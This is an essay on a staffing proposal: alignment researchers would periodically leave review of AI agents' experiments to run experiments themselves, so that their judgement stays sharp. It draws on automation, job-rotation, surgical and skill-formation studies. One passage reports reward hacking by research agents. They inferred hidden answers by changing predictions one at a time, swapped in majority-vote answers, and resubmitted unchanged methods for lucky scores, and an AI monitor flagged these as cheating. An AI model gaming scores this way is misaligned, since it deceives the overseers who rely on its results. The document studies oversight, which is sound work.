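# Rotating alignment researchers between reviewing AI work and running experiments

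## Why reviewers of AI research might need to go back to experiments

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to notice when they don't. Much of it is experimental. For example, a researcher might train a language model in a new way and measure whether it now lies less often. During 2026 it became clear that AI agents (language models that write and run code on their own for hours at a time) can do a good part of this work. As a result, the researchers responsible for it are shifting towards choosing problems and judging results.

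Rotation is a staffing proposal that responds to this shift. At set times, each reviewer stops reviewing, runs experiments for a while, and then returns to reviewing. The worry is that someone who only reads about experiments will slowly get worse at telling a sound one from a broken one.

### Who does what in an automated experiment

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known faults of language models. The agents ran on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The work on deception, one of the ten faults, is an adequate example of how such an experiment goes.

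In the study described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (the version on Anthropic's research blog), people defined deception as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. They also picked the model, Gemma-2-2B, which is small and open and had plenty of room to improve. For tests, they chose three parts of a public benchmark called MASK, on which the agents could try to raise the score, and a second benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen, Wen and Kirchner checked each candidate benchmark by hand, reading about 25 raw examples and 25 model answers before admitting it.

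From there the agents took over. Four of them surveyed the literature and wrote notes on how to reproduce each published method. Five others then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, ranked a few ideas, and wrote up its favourite as a short paper with the training objective and the data but no results. The system froze that text before training began, so that no agent could reinterpret its idea afterwards. A separate copy of Claude read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and an automatic evaluator then scored the trained model on each test:

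share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The evaluator combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that left any test at its baseline scored zero overall. The agent posted each result and started again, for up to 48 hours. People returned at the end to try the winning method on a larger model and in simulated hostile conversations, and to write the paper.

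On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, according to Anthropic's summary of the project, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%. The best human proposal came much closer, but Claude's best method still beat it by 20%. Each researcher had at most eight hours and could not try again after seeing a result, so Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison. They see the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The difference in cost also supports this division, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

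In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct labels. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for roughly $18,000.

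| Step | April 2026 (Wen and colleagues) | August 2026 (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem and the score | People | People |
| Prepare or check the test data | People | People |
| Survey earlier methods | People | Agents |
| Suggest where to start | People, in vague terms | Agents |
| Design, code, run and debug | Agents | Agents |
| Catch cheating | People | An AI monitor, under rules that people set |
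| Try the winner elsewhere, write up | People | People |

In April, agents without the starting directions drifted towards the same few ideas and made less progress. In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea with 30 that did not, and the two groups performed about equally well. The problems and models differed, so this isn't a clear trend, but people had less to do in the second project.

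In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) sorted the field's work along similar lines. Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified execution within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. For at least 18 months, people would still need to turn vague concerns into testable questions and decide which directions matter. Africa therefore recommended that the field stop funding implementation capacity and invest in senior researchers with good taste, but did not discuss where the next generation of senior researchers will acquire that taste.

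The remaining review work is demanding because agents find ways to raise a score without solving the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that one agent in the April project noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right, so it had the strong model pick that answer, ignoring the teacher. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose to work out the hidden answers. None of the authors had foreseen these tricks. In August the AI monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, most of which resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

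Reviewers need to read even honestly reported results with care. In their August project, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but at their sample sizes, a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 points or more with five of them, and all ten passed. Chen and colleagues disclose this in an appendix, but a reviewer who reads only the headline claim that the methods preserve capability will miss it.

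Checking the agents' work seems manageable for now. Wen and colleagues found that they could understand and verify the agents' solutions in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. But two of these reviewers had just spent a week tuning methods by hand on the same problem, and nobody tested how well they would have judged the agents' work without that experience.

### Bainbridge's argument

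The worry about supervisors who no longer practise long predates AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants where automatic controllers had taken over routine operation and human operators stayed to watch and step in when something went wrong. It also uses examples from aircraft flight decks.

Bainbridge argued that monitoring a plant depends on skills that people maintain only by operating it. Physical skill fades without use, so a once experienced operator who has been monitoring for a long time may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Yet they have to step in when the plant is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than running it normally.

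The loss of skill can also stay hidden for a generation. The first people to monitor an automated plant are its former manual operators, and Bainbridge describes the plant as "riding on their skills". Their successors will never have had those skills. Alignment teams in 2026 are presumably in that first generation, since most of their reviewers learned the work before agents could do it. If so, the quality of their reviewing today is weak evidence of how well these teams will review in five years.

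Bainbridge suggested, among other remedies, that operators take "hands-on control for a short period in each shift", or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. Rotating alignment researchers between reviewing AI work and running experiments applies the same idea on a larger scale.

Only part of Bainbridge's argument carries over to research. Judging a paper does not require finely timed control actions, and a reviewer usually has days to think where an operator may have minutes. The part about knowledge carries over better, if judging an experiment draws on the same knowledge as running one. Bainbridge also reasoned from studies of plant operators and of memory and attention, and did not measure how fast anyone's skill declined. A few fields now have such measurements. Communications of the ACM describes a study in which the rate at which doctors found precancerous lesions in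 colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had got used to working with it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents and make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." They respond to the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and its user must follow a plan of many steps as it unfolds. This distinction is fair for someone who approves an agent's actions live, but weaker for a researcher who reads a finished report, which is closer to judging a document.

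### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and recalled using it in 28% a year earlier. Most of this use was still close collaboration, and more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. But one person estimated that their job had shifted by 70% or more from writing new code to reviewing and revising it.

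Several interviewees worried about their skills, and some missed what they used to learn incidentally by working slowly. Someone who debugs a hard problem reads a good deal of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the whole system works in the process. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the person using it doesn't gain that understanding. A security engineer illustrated the risk with a solution Claude had proposed that was "really smart in the dangerous way", saying that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

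Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it requires coding skills that using it may weaken. One interviewee was less concerned about losing the ability to work alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely. Some engineers had started to practise deliberately. One of them sometimes didn't give Claude a problem even when Claude could certainly solve it, because "It helps me keep myself sharp." These engineers practise on their own initiative, without a schedule or any test of whether it works.

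Others were unworried. One admitted to losing skill as a software engineer but thought it would come back if needed. Another objected that talk of getting rusty assumes coding will one day return to the way it was. That objection has force against practising in order to write code again, but less against practising in order to check code, because code still has to be checked.

The survey shows little more than that people inside a laboratory noticed the problem. Answers were not anonymous, the interviews went to the first 53 people who responded, and nobody measured skills. The staff came from across the company, so the findings are about software work in general more than about alignment research. They are also old by the standards of the field. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were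 shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

### The proposal and its terms

Rotation would turn the private habit into a schedule. A few terms make it possible to compare one schedule with another.

A researcher in an *oversight role* mainly directs, reviews and approves research done by AI systems. During a *hands-on period*, the researcher stops reviewing and personally designs, runs and debugs experiments. The *gap* is the time between consecutive hands-on periods, and a *cycle* is one gap plus one hands-on period. The *hands-on share* is the fraction of a cycle spent on hands-on work.

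Here is a year for one researcher who has just finished a hands-on period. The numbers are only for illustration.

| Weeks | Work | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Reviews agents' experiments | Gap |
| 21–24 | Runs an experiment personally | Hands-on period |
| 25–44 | Reviews | Gap |
| 45–48 | Runs an experiment personally | Hands-on period |
| 49–52 | Reviews | Start of the next gap |

Each reviewer spends four weeks of every 24-week cycle, or one sixth of the time, running experiments. If six reviewers start their cycles four weeks apart, exactly one is away at any time, so a team that needs five reviewers on duty has to employ six. Other schedules give the same share, but one week in every six may be too short to finish an experiment, and eight weeks in every 48 leaves 40 weeks in which skills can fade.

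Fixing rotation dates in advance is better than waiting until reviewers start to miss things, because training that begins after a problem appears cannot protect the decisions people made before the training took effect. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) builds this point into a mathematical model.

All of this assumes, plausibly, that reviewers need some of the skills of those who do the work. The assumption matters most where a person, rather than a trustworthy benchmark, has to judge whether a method works. In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith adds a reason why that judgement may have to be better than it used to be. Reviewers often have good grounds to believe that a human colleague was honestly trying to get the work right. They have weaker grounds to believe this of an AI system, so more depends on reading the work itself.

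Three general web searches, one of which named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, found no laboratory or safety institute that schedules a rotation between reviewing AI work and running experiments. The searches did not name any safety institute or cover news archives, so they could have missed one. Anthropic wrote in its staff survey that it was considering "new pathways for role evolution or reskilling", but did not mention a rotation.

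*Position: Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a 2026 conference paper, calls for research into a "Strategic Human Capacity Reserve" that would maintain technical skills across a whole society. Mitchell and colleagues come closer to the rotation discussed here. They recommend that organisations move people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and have them regularly do their underlying work without AI. They also recommend planting known errors in agents' output and responding to a missed one with a break, a rotation or retraining. In their single sentence on rotation, they give it two aims, to relieve fatigue and to prevent the surrender of judgement that comes with long exposure to agents, but they don't specify how long rotations should last or how often they should happen. The two aims may need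 very different schedules, since an afternoon away can rest a tired reviewer but will hardly restore a lost skill.

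## What job rotation means in industry and what studies of it have found

Employers began rotating staff in the 1940s and 1950s to remedy the narrow, repetitive jobs that factories had created earlier in the century. *More Hype Than Substance?* (Mlekus and Maier, 2021) reports that more than half of US organisations in a 2014–15 survey practised job rotation, and that there are over 800 publications on the subject. Most of this research is about whether rotation makes people happier, more versatile or more productive. Sending alignment reviewers back to run experiments is instead meant to preserve a skill they already have.

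### Job rotation, task rotation and secondment

In *job rotation*, an employee makes a planned move to a different job or department with no change in pay or rank. For example, an accountant might move to auditing after two years in treasury. *Task rotation* is a planned alternation between tasks within one job, as when an assembly worker changes stations every two hours. Researchers often use one term for the other, so Mlekus and Maier classified each study by what it had measured rather than by the term it used. A one-way secondment differs from both because the employee joins another team for a fixed time with no second visit planned.

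The review article *Job rotation* contrasts two uses of the term. Ergonomists use it for moving manual workers between stations every few hours and then back again. In business schools, it means that trainee managers spend months or years in each post and generally don't go back. A rotation for alignment reviewers would return them to their old work, as in ergonomics, but with longer periods in each role, as in management training.

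By the definitions above, rotating alignment researchers between review and experiments is task rotation, since they keep the same post, pay and team. But a reviewer who has not trained a model for five months has more to relearn than an assembly worker who moves to the next station. Mlekus and Maier cite Eriksson and Ortega's argument that rotation within a function is efficient only when workers already know the tasks and need little training. Most current reviewers probably meet that condition, but people hired straight into review would not.

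### What employers want from rotation

The oldest purpose of job rotation is to relieve monotony and physical strain, and whether it does so depends on what the other task is. Mlekus and Maier found that in studies comparing rotation with constant heavy work, rotating workers had fewer muscle and joint complaints and a lower physical workload. Compared with workers who did only light work, they had slightly more complaints and a slightly higher workload, though these differences could be due to chance. By analogy, a tired reviewer may not find debugging a difficult training run restful.

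Employers also rotate people to broaden their knowledge. In *Career-Related Antecedents and Outcomes of Job Rotation*, Campion, Cheraskin and Stevens (1994) studied the finance staff of the drug company Eli Lilly, who changed jobs about every 2.3 years and usually did not return to a former one. An executive there said rotation builds "business people as opposed to experts." Rotation also made staffing more flexible. Jobs often stayed empty for a while as people moved, so the company cut each unit's budget by 3% to reflect the salaries it saved.

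Other rotations protect independence. For example, audit firms replace the partner in charge of a client's audit so that the partner and the client don't grow too close.

Researchers list keeping existing skills as a benefit of job rotation more often than they measure it. *Designing Cyclic Job Rotations to Reduce the Exposure to Ergonomics Risk Factors* lists it. Vadeboncoeur, Pellerin and colleagues (2026) also list it in *Daily Job Rotation Strategies in Industry 5.0*, but none of the ten factory studies they reviewed had skill retention as its stated objective. Mlekus and Maier analysed every outcome that at least three independent samples had measured. Skill retention was not among the resulting 18 outcomes, so probably very few studies had measured it.

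The dissertation *Work Design in Times of Digitalization* (Mlekus, 2021) comes closest to addressing the concern about alignment reviewers. It proposes rotation as a remedy for technology that assists workers so much that they no longer need their skills. In two experiments, with 135 and 159 participants, Mlekus described a workplace where a digital assistant either told workers when to switch tasks or only guided them through each step. Participants expected to be more satisfied in the job with rotation, but they only imagined doing the work, so the experiments did not test whether rotation preserves skill.

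### Two hard cases

Mlekus distinguishes job rotation, in which an employee is responsible for one job or task at a time, from job enlargement, in which the employer adds tasks to an existing job. A manager who codes on Fridays has an enlarged job if they are still responsible for the team that day, but is rotating between tasks if they hand the team to a deputy every Friday. Either way, the manager divides each week between the two kinds of work, whereas the alignment proposal has separate gaps and hands-on periods.

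A reviewer lent to another team's review board is on secondment, or in job rotation if the loans recur on a schedule. The reviewer may learn about new methods, and may judge more freely than someone who works beside the people under review, but still spends no time running experiments. A laboratory could therefore report that all its reviewers rotate even if none of them has run an experiment in years.

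### Mlekus and Maier's meta-analysis

Mlekus and Maier's meta-analysis combined 253 results from 56 earlier studies of job rotation, with 284,086 participants. In 46 of these studies, the researchers recorded who rotated and how those people were doing, but did not decide who rotated. Eight were experiments, and two were quasi-experiments, which typically compare groups that the researchers did not form at random.

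The table lists the average correlations. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with rotation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour flexibility | 3 | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.55 |
| Career success | 3 | 0.31 | 0.11 to 0.51 |
| Job satisfaction | 8 | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| General psychological health | 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.36 |
| Speed of product development | 3 | 0.17 | −0.09 to 0.42 |
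| Commitment to the organisation | 7 | 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Individual performance | 10 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Productivity | 3 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Less stress and burnout | 10 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Competence development | 4 | 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.30 |
| Financial performance | 6 | 0.13 | −0.03 to 0.30 |
| Work motivation | 6 | 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 5 | 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.30 |
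| Lower turnover | 5 | 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.29 |
| Job involvement | 6 | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.26 |

The three remaining outcomes, all concerning physical health, had overall correlations between 0.08 and 0.13. Their intervals reached zero, so these results are not statistically significant, meaning that the data are compatible with no relationship.

A correlation of 0.13 is small. In a firm with 400 workers, of whom 200 rotate and 200 are good performers, it would mean 113 good performers among those who rotate and 87 among those who don't, compared with about 100 in each group if rotation and performance were unrelated. A manager who met a few people from each group would not notice the difference. For labour flexibility, the equivalent numbers are 132 and 68, but that link is close to true by definition, since people who have learned several jobs can fill several jobs.

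Competence development is the outcome most relevant to the alignment proposal, and its correlation with job rotation was not statistically significant. The estimate is the same as for individual performance but less certain, because it comes from four studies instead of ten. This evidence is too limited to show whether rotation builds competence. It also concerns gaining skills, which may need a different schedule from keeping them.

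Two further comparisons weaken the case for rotation. Rotation's correlation with organisational performance, which includes individual performance and productivity, was 0.18 when people rated performance by questionnaire, but practically zero when studies used objective measures such as company data. Its correlation with learning and development was weaker by 0.43 in studies that measured the outcome after the rotation than in those that measured both at once. If rotation caused the learning, one would expect a smaller difference.

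There is also little basis for choosing between the two types of rotation. Job rotation had a correlation of 0.21 with learning and development, and task rotation had a correlation of 0.09, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Mlekus and Maier advise employers to prefer job rotation when learning is the goal, but these correlations are too weak a basis for that advice.

### Why selection can produce these correlations

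In the imaginary firm, rotation could also correlate with performance without affecting it. Suppose managers slightly prefer to rotate good performers, and choose 113 of the 200 good performers and 87 of the 200 others. The correlation between being chosen and performing well would be 0.13 before anyone changed jobs.

At Eli Lilly, Campion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between employees' performance ratings and how often they rotated. Newer employees also rotated far more than long-serving ones. In a later account of the study, *Study Clarifies Job-rotation Benefits*, Campion (1996) thought it likely that managers used rotation to reward good employees. A company that values rotation may also give higher ratings to people who rotate.

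Employees also select themselves for rotation. At Eli Lilly, about 75% of early-career managers wanted to rotate, compared with 27% of executives. Rotation there was a route to promotion, so executives had less to gain from it. Senior alignment researchers might be similarly reluctant, although they may have gone longest without running an experiment.

Rotation can also raise performance without teaching staff anything. *Job rotation as a learning mechanism* argues that firms rotate people to find out how productive they are and which jobs are profitable. Staff who then settle into suitable jobs will perform better, but this would not help a reviewer who always returns to the same job.

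In the Eli Lilly study, finance staff thought, on average, that rotation improved technical skills such as accounting more than business or administrative ones. But staff who had rotated more often did not rate the technical benefit any higher (the correlation was 0.01), though they did tend to rate the business benefit higher (0.27). These ratings are opinions about rotation in general, not test results, and they concern people learning new jobs. Still, they give little reason to expect that rotation by itself will maintain technical expertise.

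### Experiments and production records

Random assignment removes selection bias, but few studies of rotation use it. Mlekus and Maier found no significant difference between the results of correlational studies and experiments or quasi-experiments. This is mildly reassuring, though they could easily have missed a difference with ten studies spread over many outcomes.

In a field experiment, Gong and Png (2022) moved supermarket cashiers between their usual job, in which they scan goods and take payment, and one in which they only scan. The cashiers scanned over 10% faster when they only scanned. In the usual job, they took longer over payments when they had scanned faster, which suggests that effort spent on one task left less for the other. Mixing tasks therefore slows work, but cashiers switch tasks with every customer. A reviewer who changes work every few months would be slowed much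 less.

*Job rotation and workers' performance* (Garcia-Couto and Gomez, 2025) reports a randomized laboratory experiment in which participants searched for letters or added numbers. In one condition, participants competed for the right to choose their task. Productivity rose and stayed higher, but the prize may have caused this rather than the change of task. The best workers often kept the same task.

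Vadeboncoeur and colleagues found only three factory studies of daily rotation that reported on performance. In one, 422 car workers generally believed that rotation had improved productivity and quality, but production records suggested that both had fallen. In another, which followed a shoe factory for three and a half years, rework and waste fell after rotation began, but output was no faster. The factory had introduced self-managing teams at the same time, so rotation may not have caused the improvement. The third study relied on participants' own judgements and was inconclusive.

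Chotiputsilp and colleagues registered a larger trial, *Job rotation and worker performance* (2023), that may eventually give a clearer answer. They planned to randomly assign 500 to 1,000 workers at a garment maker in Southeast Asia either to one job or to a programme in which they try two others for a week each. The outcomes include a skills assessment, but the registration, last updated in March 2024, has no results. The trial is mainly about whether people find work that suits them, so even a clear result would not show how to keep a skill from fading.

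### Software developers and operations at Google

Some companies also rotate staff in software engineering, which is closer to research. *Work Design and Job Rotation in Software Engineering* (2019) gives the example of a developer who moves to customer support so that more people in the company share the same knowledge. It lists eight benefits and nine limitations of rotation in software companies. These come mainly from qualitative studies, which can identify effects but not measure their size.

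In Google's Mission Control programme, product developers spend six months as site reliability engineers, the software engineers who keep services such as Search and Gmail running. Newson (2016) wrote in *Adventures in SRE-land* that the goal was for more engineers to understand the challenges of building and operating a highly reliable service. About half of the participants stayed in operations afterwards. A speaker in an interview published by Container Solutions said that any developer could take part with a manager's permission.

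Although it is called a rotation programme, Mission Control is closer to a secondment, and many participants don't return to their old teams. Participants volunteer, so their later success would be poor evidence that six months in operations improves developers in general. An alignment team that copied the programme would need to plan for people who don't want to return. If half of its reviewers stayed with their experiments, it would be short of reviewers after the first cycle.

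The other arrangement is meant specifically to maintain a skill. Site reliability engineers at Google spend at least half of their time on engineering projects, many of which automate operations. They also take turns on call, when they must respond to failures within minutes. Google's *Being On-Call* recommends that every engineer be on call at least once or twice a quarter. Engineers who go longer without working on the live systems can become overconfident or underconfident, and discover what they have forgotten only when something breaks. Bainbridge had a similar worry about plant operators. Google's answer is to schedule on-call shifts regularly, rather than wait until engineers make mistakes.

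The rule also limits the size of a team. If two people are on call at a time for week-long shifts, a 13-week quarter has 26 shifts, enough for one each on a team of 26 or two each on a team of 13. Google separately caps on-call work at a quarter of an engineer's time, which requires at least eight people at a single site. An alignment team could similarly set upper and lower limits on hands-on time, but Google gives no measurements showing that once or twice a quarter is enough.

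Being on call also does not guarantee practice. Google wants a typical day to have no incidents, so an engineer may finish a shift without diagnosing a serious failure. To make up for quiet periods, Google recommends troubleshooting exercises and runs an annual company-wide disaster drill.

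## What counts as hands-on work and what it restores

An alignment researcher could spend a month away from review without practising anything that reviewing requires. Whether the month was worthwhile depends on what it was meant to restore. It might be meant to restore attention, since a reviewer who has read fifty sound reports in a row may skim the next one, or the skill of recognising errors, which even an alert reviewer can lack. Hands-on work might also restore knowledge of current tools, because the software for training and testing models changes quickly and new versions fail in new ways.

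Restoring attention, skill and tool knowledge takes different amounts and kinds of work. An hour on the right task may be enough to revive attention, but skill and tool knowledge probably take days or weeks. An experiment that gives good practice in spotting errors may teach nothing about current tools.

### Attention to a system that rarely fails

Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge recommended alarms to deal with inattention, and a short period of manual control in each shift to maintain operators' skills.

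Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a period of manual work also makes people better monitors. In three 30-minute flight simulation sessions, participants did the tracking and fuel management themselves while an automatic system handled engine status. The system sometimes failed, and participants had to notice the failures.

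In one group, everyone took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the system. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did this. That is a small-scale version of rotation triggered by test results. The control groups' task stayed automated throughout.

All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that had a manual spell detected significantly more after it. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, puts the improvement at about 66%. If that is a relative gain, someone who had been catching 30% of failures would then catch about 50%.

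The manual spell ended roughly 50 minutes into a 90-minute experiment, so the benefit lasted for up to 40 minutes, and nobody knows whether it would still have been there the next day. The experiment also had no group that took a 10-minute break instead, so participants may have improved because they had relearned how the engine task behaves, or only because they had done something different for a while.

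Later results are mixed. *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013) compared four groups that returned to manual control halfway through a similar simulation with a group that did not. The return to manual control made no significant difference. Mouloua worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation. But with only 60 participants across the five groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, although it did find that people monitored better on one version of the simulation software than on the other.

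Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured where people looked while they did three tasks at once, one of them automated, for 90 minutes. Some participants had planned sessions in which they took over the automated task. People whose automation never failed looked at it less and less without these sessions, and this decline was much smaller with them. People need to look at a display to notice a failure on it, but Bainbridge's example of the log suggests that looking isn't enough.

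O'Hara and Higgins searched for direct tests of whether changing the level of automation helps people manage automation failures. They found only the 1996 experiment and called the support "quite limited". They also warned that many experiments in this area used simplified desktop simulations and inexperienced participants with little training.

Alignment reviewers read reports at their own pace, which is less taxing on attention than watching gauges. But like the participants, they rarely see failures. In the August 2026 project by Chen and colleagues, a person reading every attempt would have seen about forty apparently honest attempts for each suspect one. To stay alert, a reviewer could score 25 model answers by hand before looking at the evaluator's scores. This would take about an hour and could be done on any working day. If attention were the only concern, there would be little reason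 to take anyone out of review for a month.

### Recognising errors

Even an attentive reviewer has to know what a broken experiment looks like. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. An experienced researcher can see that a result is too clean, or that a curve has the wrong shape, without being able to fully explain how. Published papers leave out this knowledge and most failed attempts.

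Bisht and colleagues use this to argue that AI systems trained on papers lack an important part of science. Their examples come mainly from laboratory work on materials, but the argument applies equally to a person who reads only finished reports. They also give evidence that failures are informative. In a 2016 study by Raccuglia and others, a model trained on chemists' unpublished failed attempts chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did.

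Some of the best measurements of what happens when experts stop practising come from surgery. In *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014) studied 188 heart surgeons who performed 56,315 coronary bypass operations in Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2010. For each operation, they counted the days since the surgeon had last operated. They compared surgeons with themselves at other times and adjusted for the patient's age, illnesses and other characteristics.

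Each additional day away raised the patient's risk of dying in hospital by up to 0.067 percentage points, or about seven deaths per 10,000 operations. The average risk was 2.72%. Each additional day also lowered the cost of the hospital stay by about 0.6%, or $210.

The fall in cost helps to explain the deaths. Hockenberry and Helmchen suppose that a patient develops a life-threatening complication with probability *p*. The surgeon notices and successfully treats a share *r* of complications, and treating one costs *c*. With *a* as the fixed cost of the operation, this gives:

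risk of death = *p* × (1 − *r*)

expected cost = *a* + *p* × *r* × *c*

If time away made surgeons slower or clumsier, *c* would rise, and operations would cost more without becoming more dangerous. If it made them miss complications, *r* would fall and more patients would die, but the average cost would go down because missed complications go untreated. For example, suppose *p* is 10% and *c* is $20,000. If *r* falls from 75% to 70%, the risk of death rises from 2.5% to 3%, while spending on complications falls from $1,500 to $1,400 per patient.

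In Pennsylvania, deaths rose and costs fell, so missed complications must have outweighed any loss of efficiency. The cost comparison accounted for whether the patient died, so the savings did not come only from patients who died early in their stay.

A reviewer who lost skill in the same way would be hard to spot from workload figures. Someone who notices fewer problems raises fewer objections, asks for fewer repeat experiments and finishes sooner, so a laboratory that tracked only how many reports each reviewer cleared per week would mistake the decline for an improvement.

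Surgeons don't receive patients at random, which could distort these results. If they chose easy cases after a break, the true effect would be larger than the estimate, and if they took the sickest patients first, it would be smaller. Surgeons have little choice over emergency patients, so Hockenberry and Helmchen looked separately at 9,853 emergency patients of 93 surgeons who did at least 100 bypasses a year. For them, each day away raised the risk of death by 0.398 percentage points, about 11% of the group's average risk. Surgeons returning from longer breaks also didn't treat patients with noticeably more illnesses or heart attacks. Patient selection therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

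The shortness of the breaks is a more serious problem for the comparison with alignment. On average, a surgeon had last operated two days earlier, and most had operated within the past week. Extrapolating the estimate to a 20-week gap would imply a nine-percentage-point increase in the risk of death, which is far beyond what the data can support. Hockenberry and Helmchen expect skill to fall fastest in the first few days.

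A heart surgeon is also unlikely to forget what a complication looks like over a long weekend. The surgeon more plausibly becomes less ready to look for one, which is closer to a change in attention than in skill. Hockenberry and Helmchen could not separate the abilities involved with their data. They suggest remedies such as checklists and more reliance on the rest of the surgical team, which suit lapses in attention better than lost knowledge. Their study is therefore good evidence that experts miss more after time away, but weaker evidence that they have forgotten what they knew.

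### Whether the experiments must match the work under review

Hockenberry and Helmchen measured time away in two ways, which matters for choosing experiments. The figures above count days since the surgeon's last operation of any kind. When they counted days since the last bypass instead, the effect on deaths was smaller, and across all patients it was not statistically significant. For emergency patients of the busiest surgeons, the effect was about 0.21 percentage points a day, compared with 0.40 when counting from the last operation of any kind.

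The likely reason is that surgeons stay in practice by doing related operations. Between bypasses, these surgeons typically replaced or repaired heart valves, operated on other vessels in the chest and implanted devices. Counting days since the last bypass groups a surgeon who did a bypass ten days ago and replaced a valve yesterday with one who has just returned from a ten-day holiday, which hides much of the harm the holiday did. An earlier study of surgeons in Taiwan counted only the time between bypasses, so Hockenberry and Helmchen think it probably underestimated the effect.

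By analogy, someone who reviews work on deception does not have to run experiments on deception during the hands-on period. Training a small model to flatter users less involves many of the same decisions, such as which baseline is fair, whether test data has leaked into the training data, and whether a higher score reflects a real change. A laboratory can therefore choose experiments that are small enough to finish in that time, or that it needs anyway.

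This freedom has limits. The other operations were also surgery on the heart and nearby vessels, where the patient could bleed or die. They required much of the same judgement, and surgeons saw the results quickly. The study gives no evidence that a month of building dashboards or tidying a codebase would keep a reviewer good at spotting broken experiments.

### Learning tools with and without AI

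A researcher who returns to experiments in 2026 will want an AI to help with them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how such help affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned half of the programmers to work with an AI chat assistant and half to work without one. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks in Trio, and could use written instructions and web search. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, could see the participant's code and could write a full correct solution on request. Both groups then took a 27-point quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the concepts and could read Trio code and find bugs in it. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because AI or a web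 search can easily correct syntax errors.

According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. (Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points, which would be closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The AI group was slightly faster, but that could be due to chance. In an analysis Shen and Tamkin had not planned in advance, the gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions, which most resemble a reviewer's job.

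Their explanation is that people learn to debug by running into errors. The median participant in the group without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the group with AI. Many errors were typing mistakes that taught people little, but some came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people without AI ran into far more of those. Of the 12 participants who finished both tasks without an error, only two had worked without AI.

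By watching recordings of the participants' screens, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How the participants used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote the code, then they asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| They asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| They asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
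| It wrote all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| They began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
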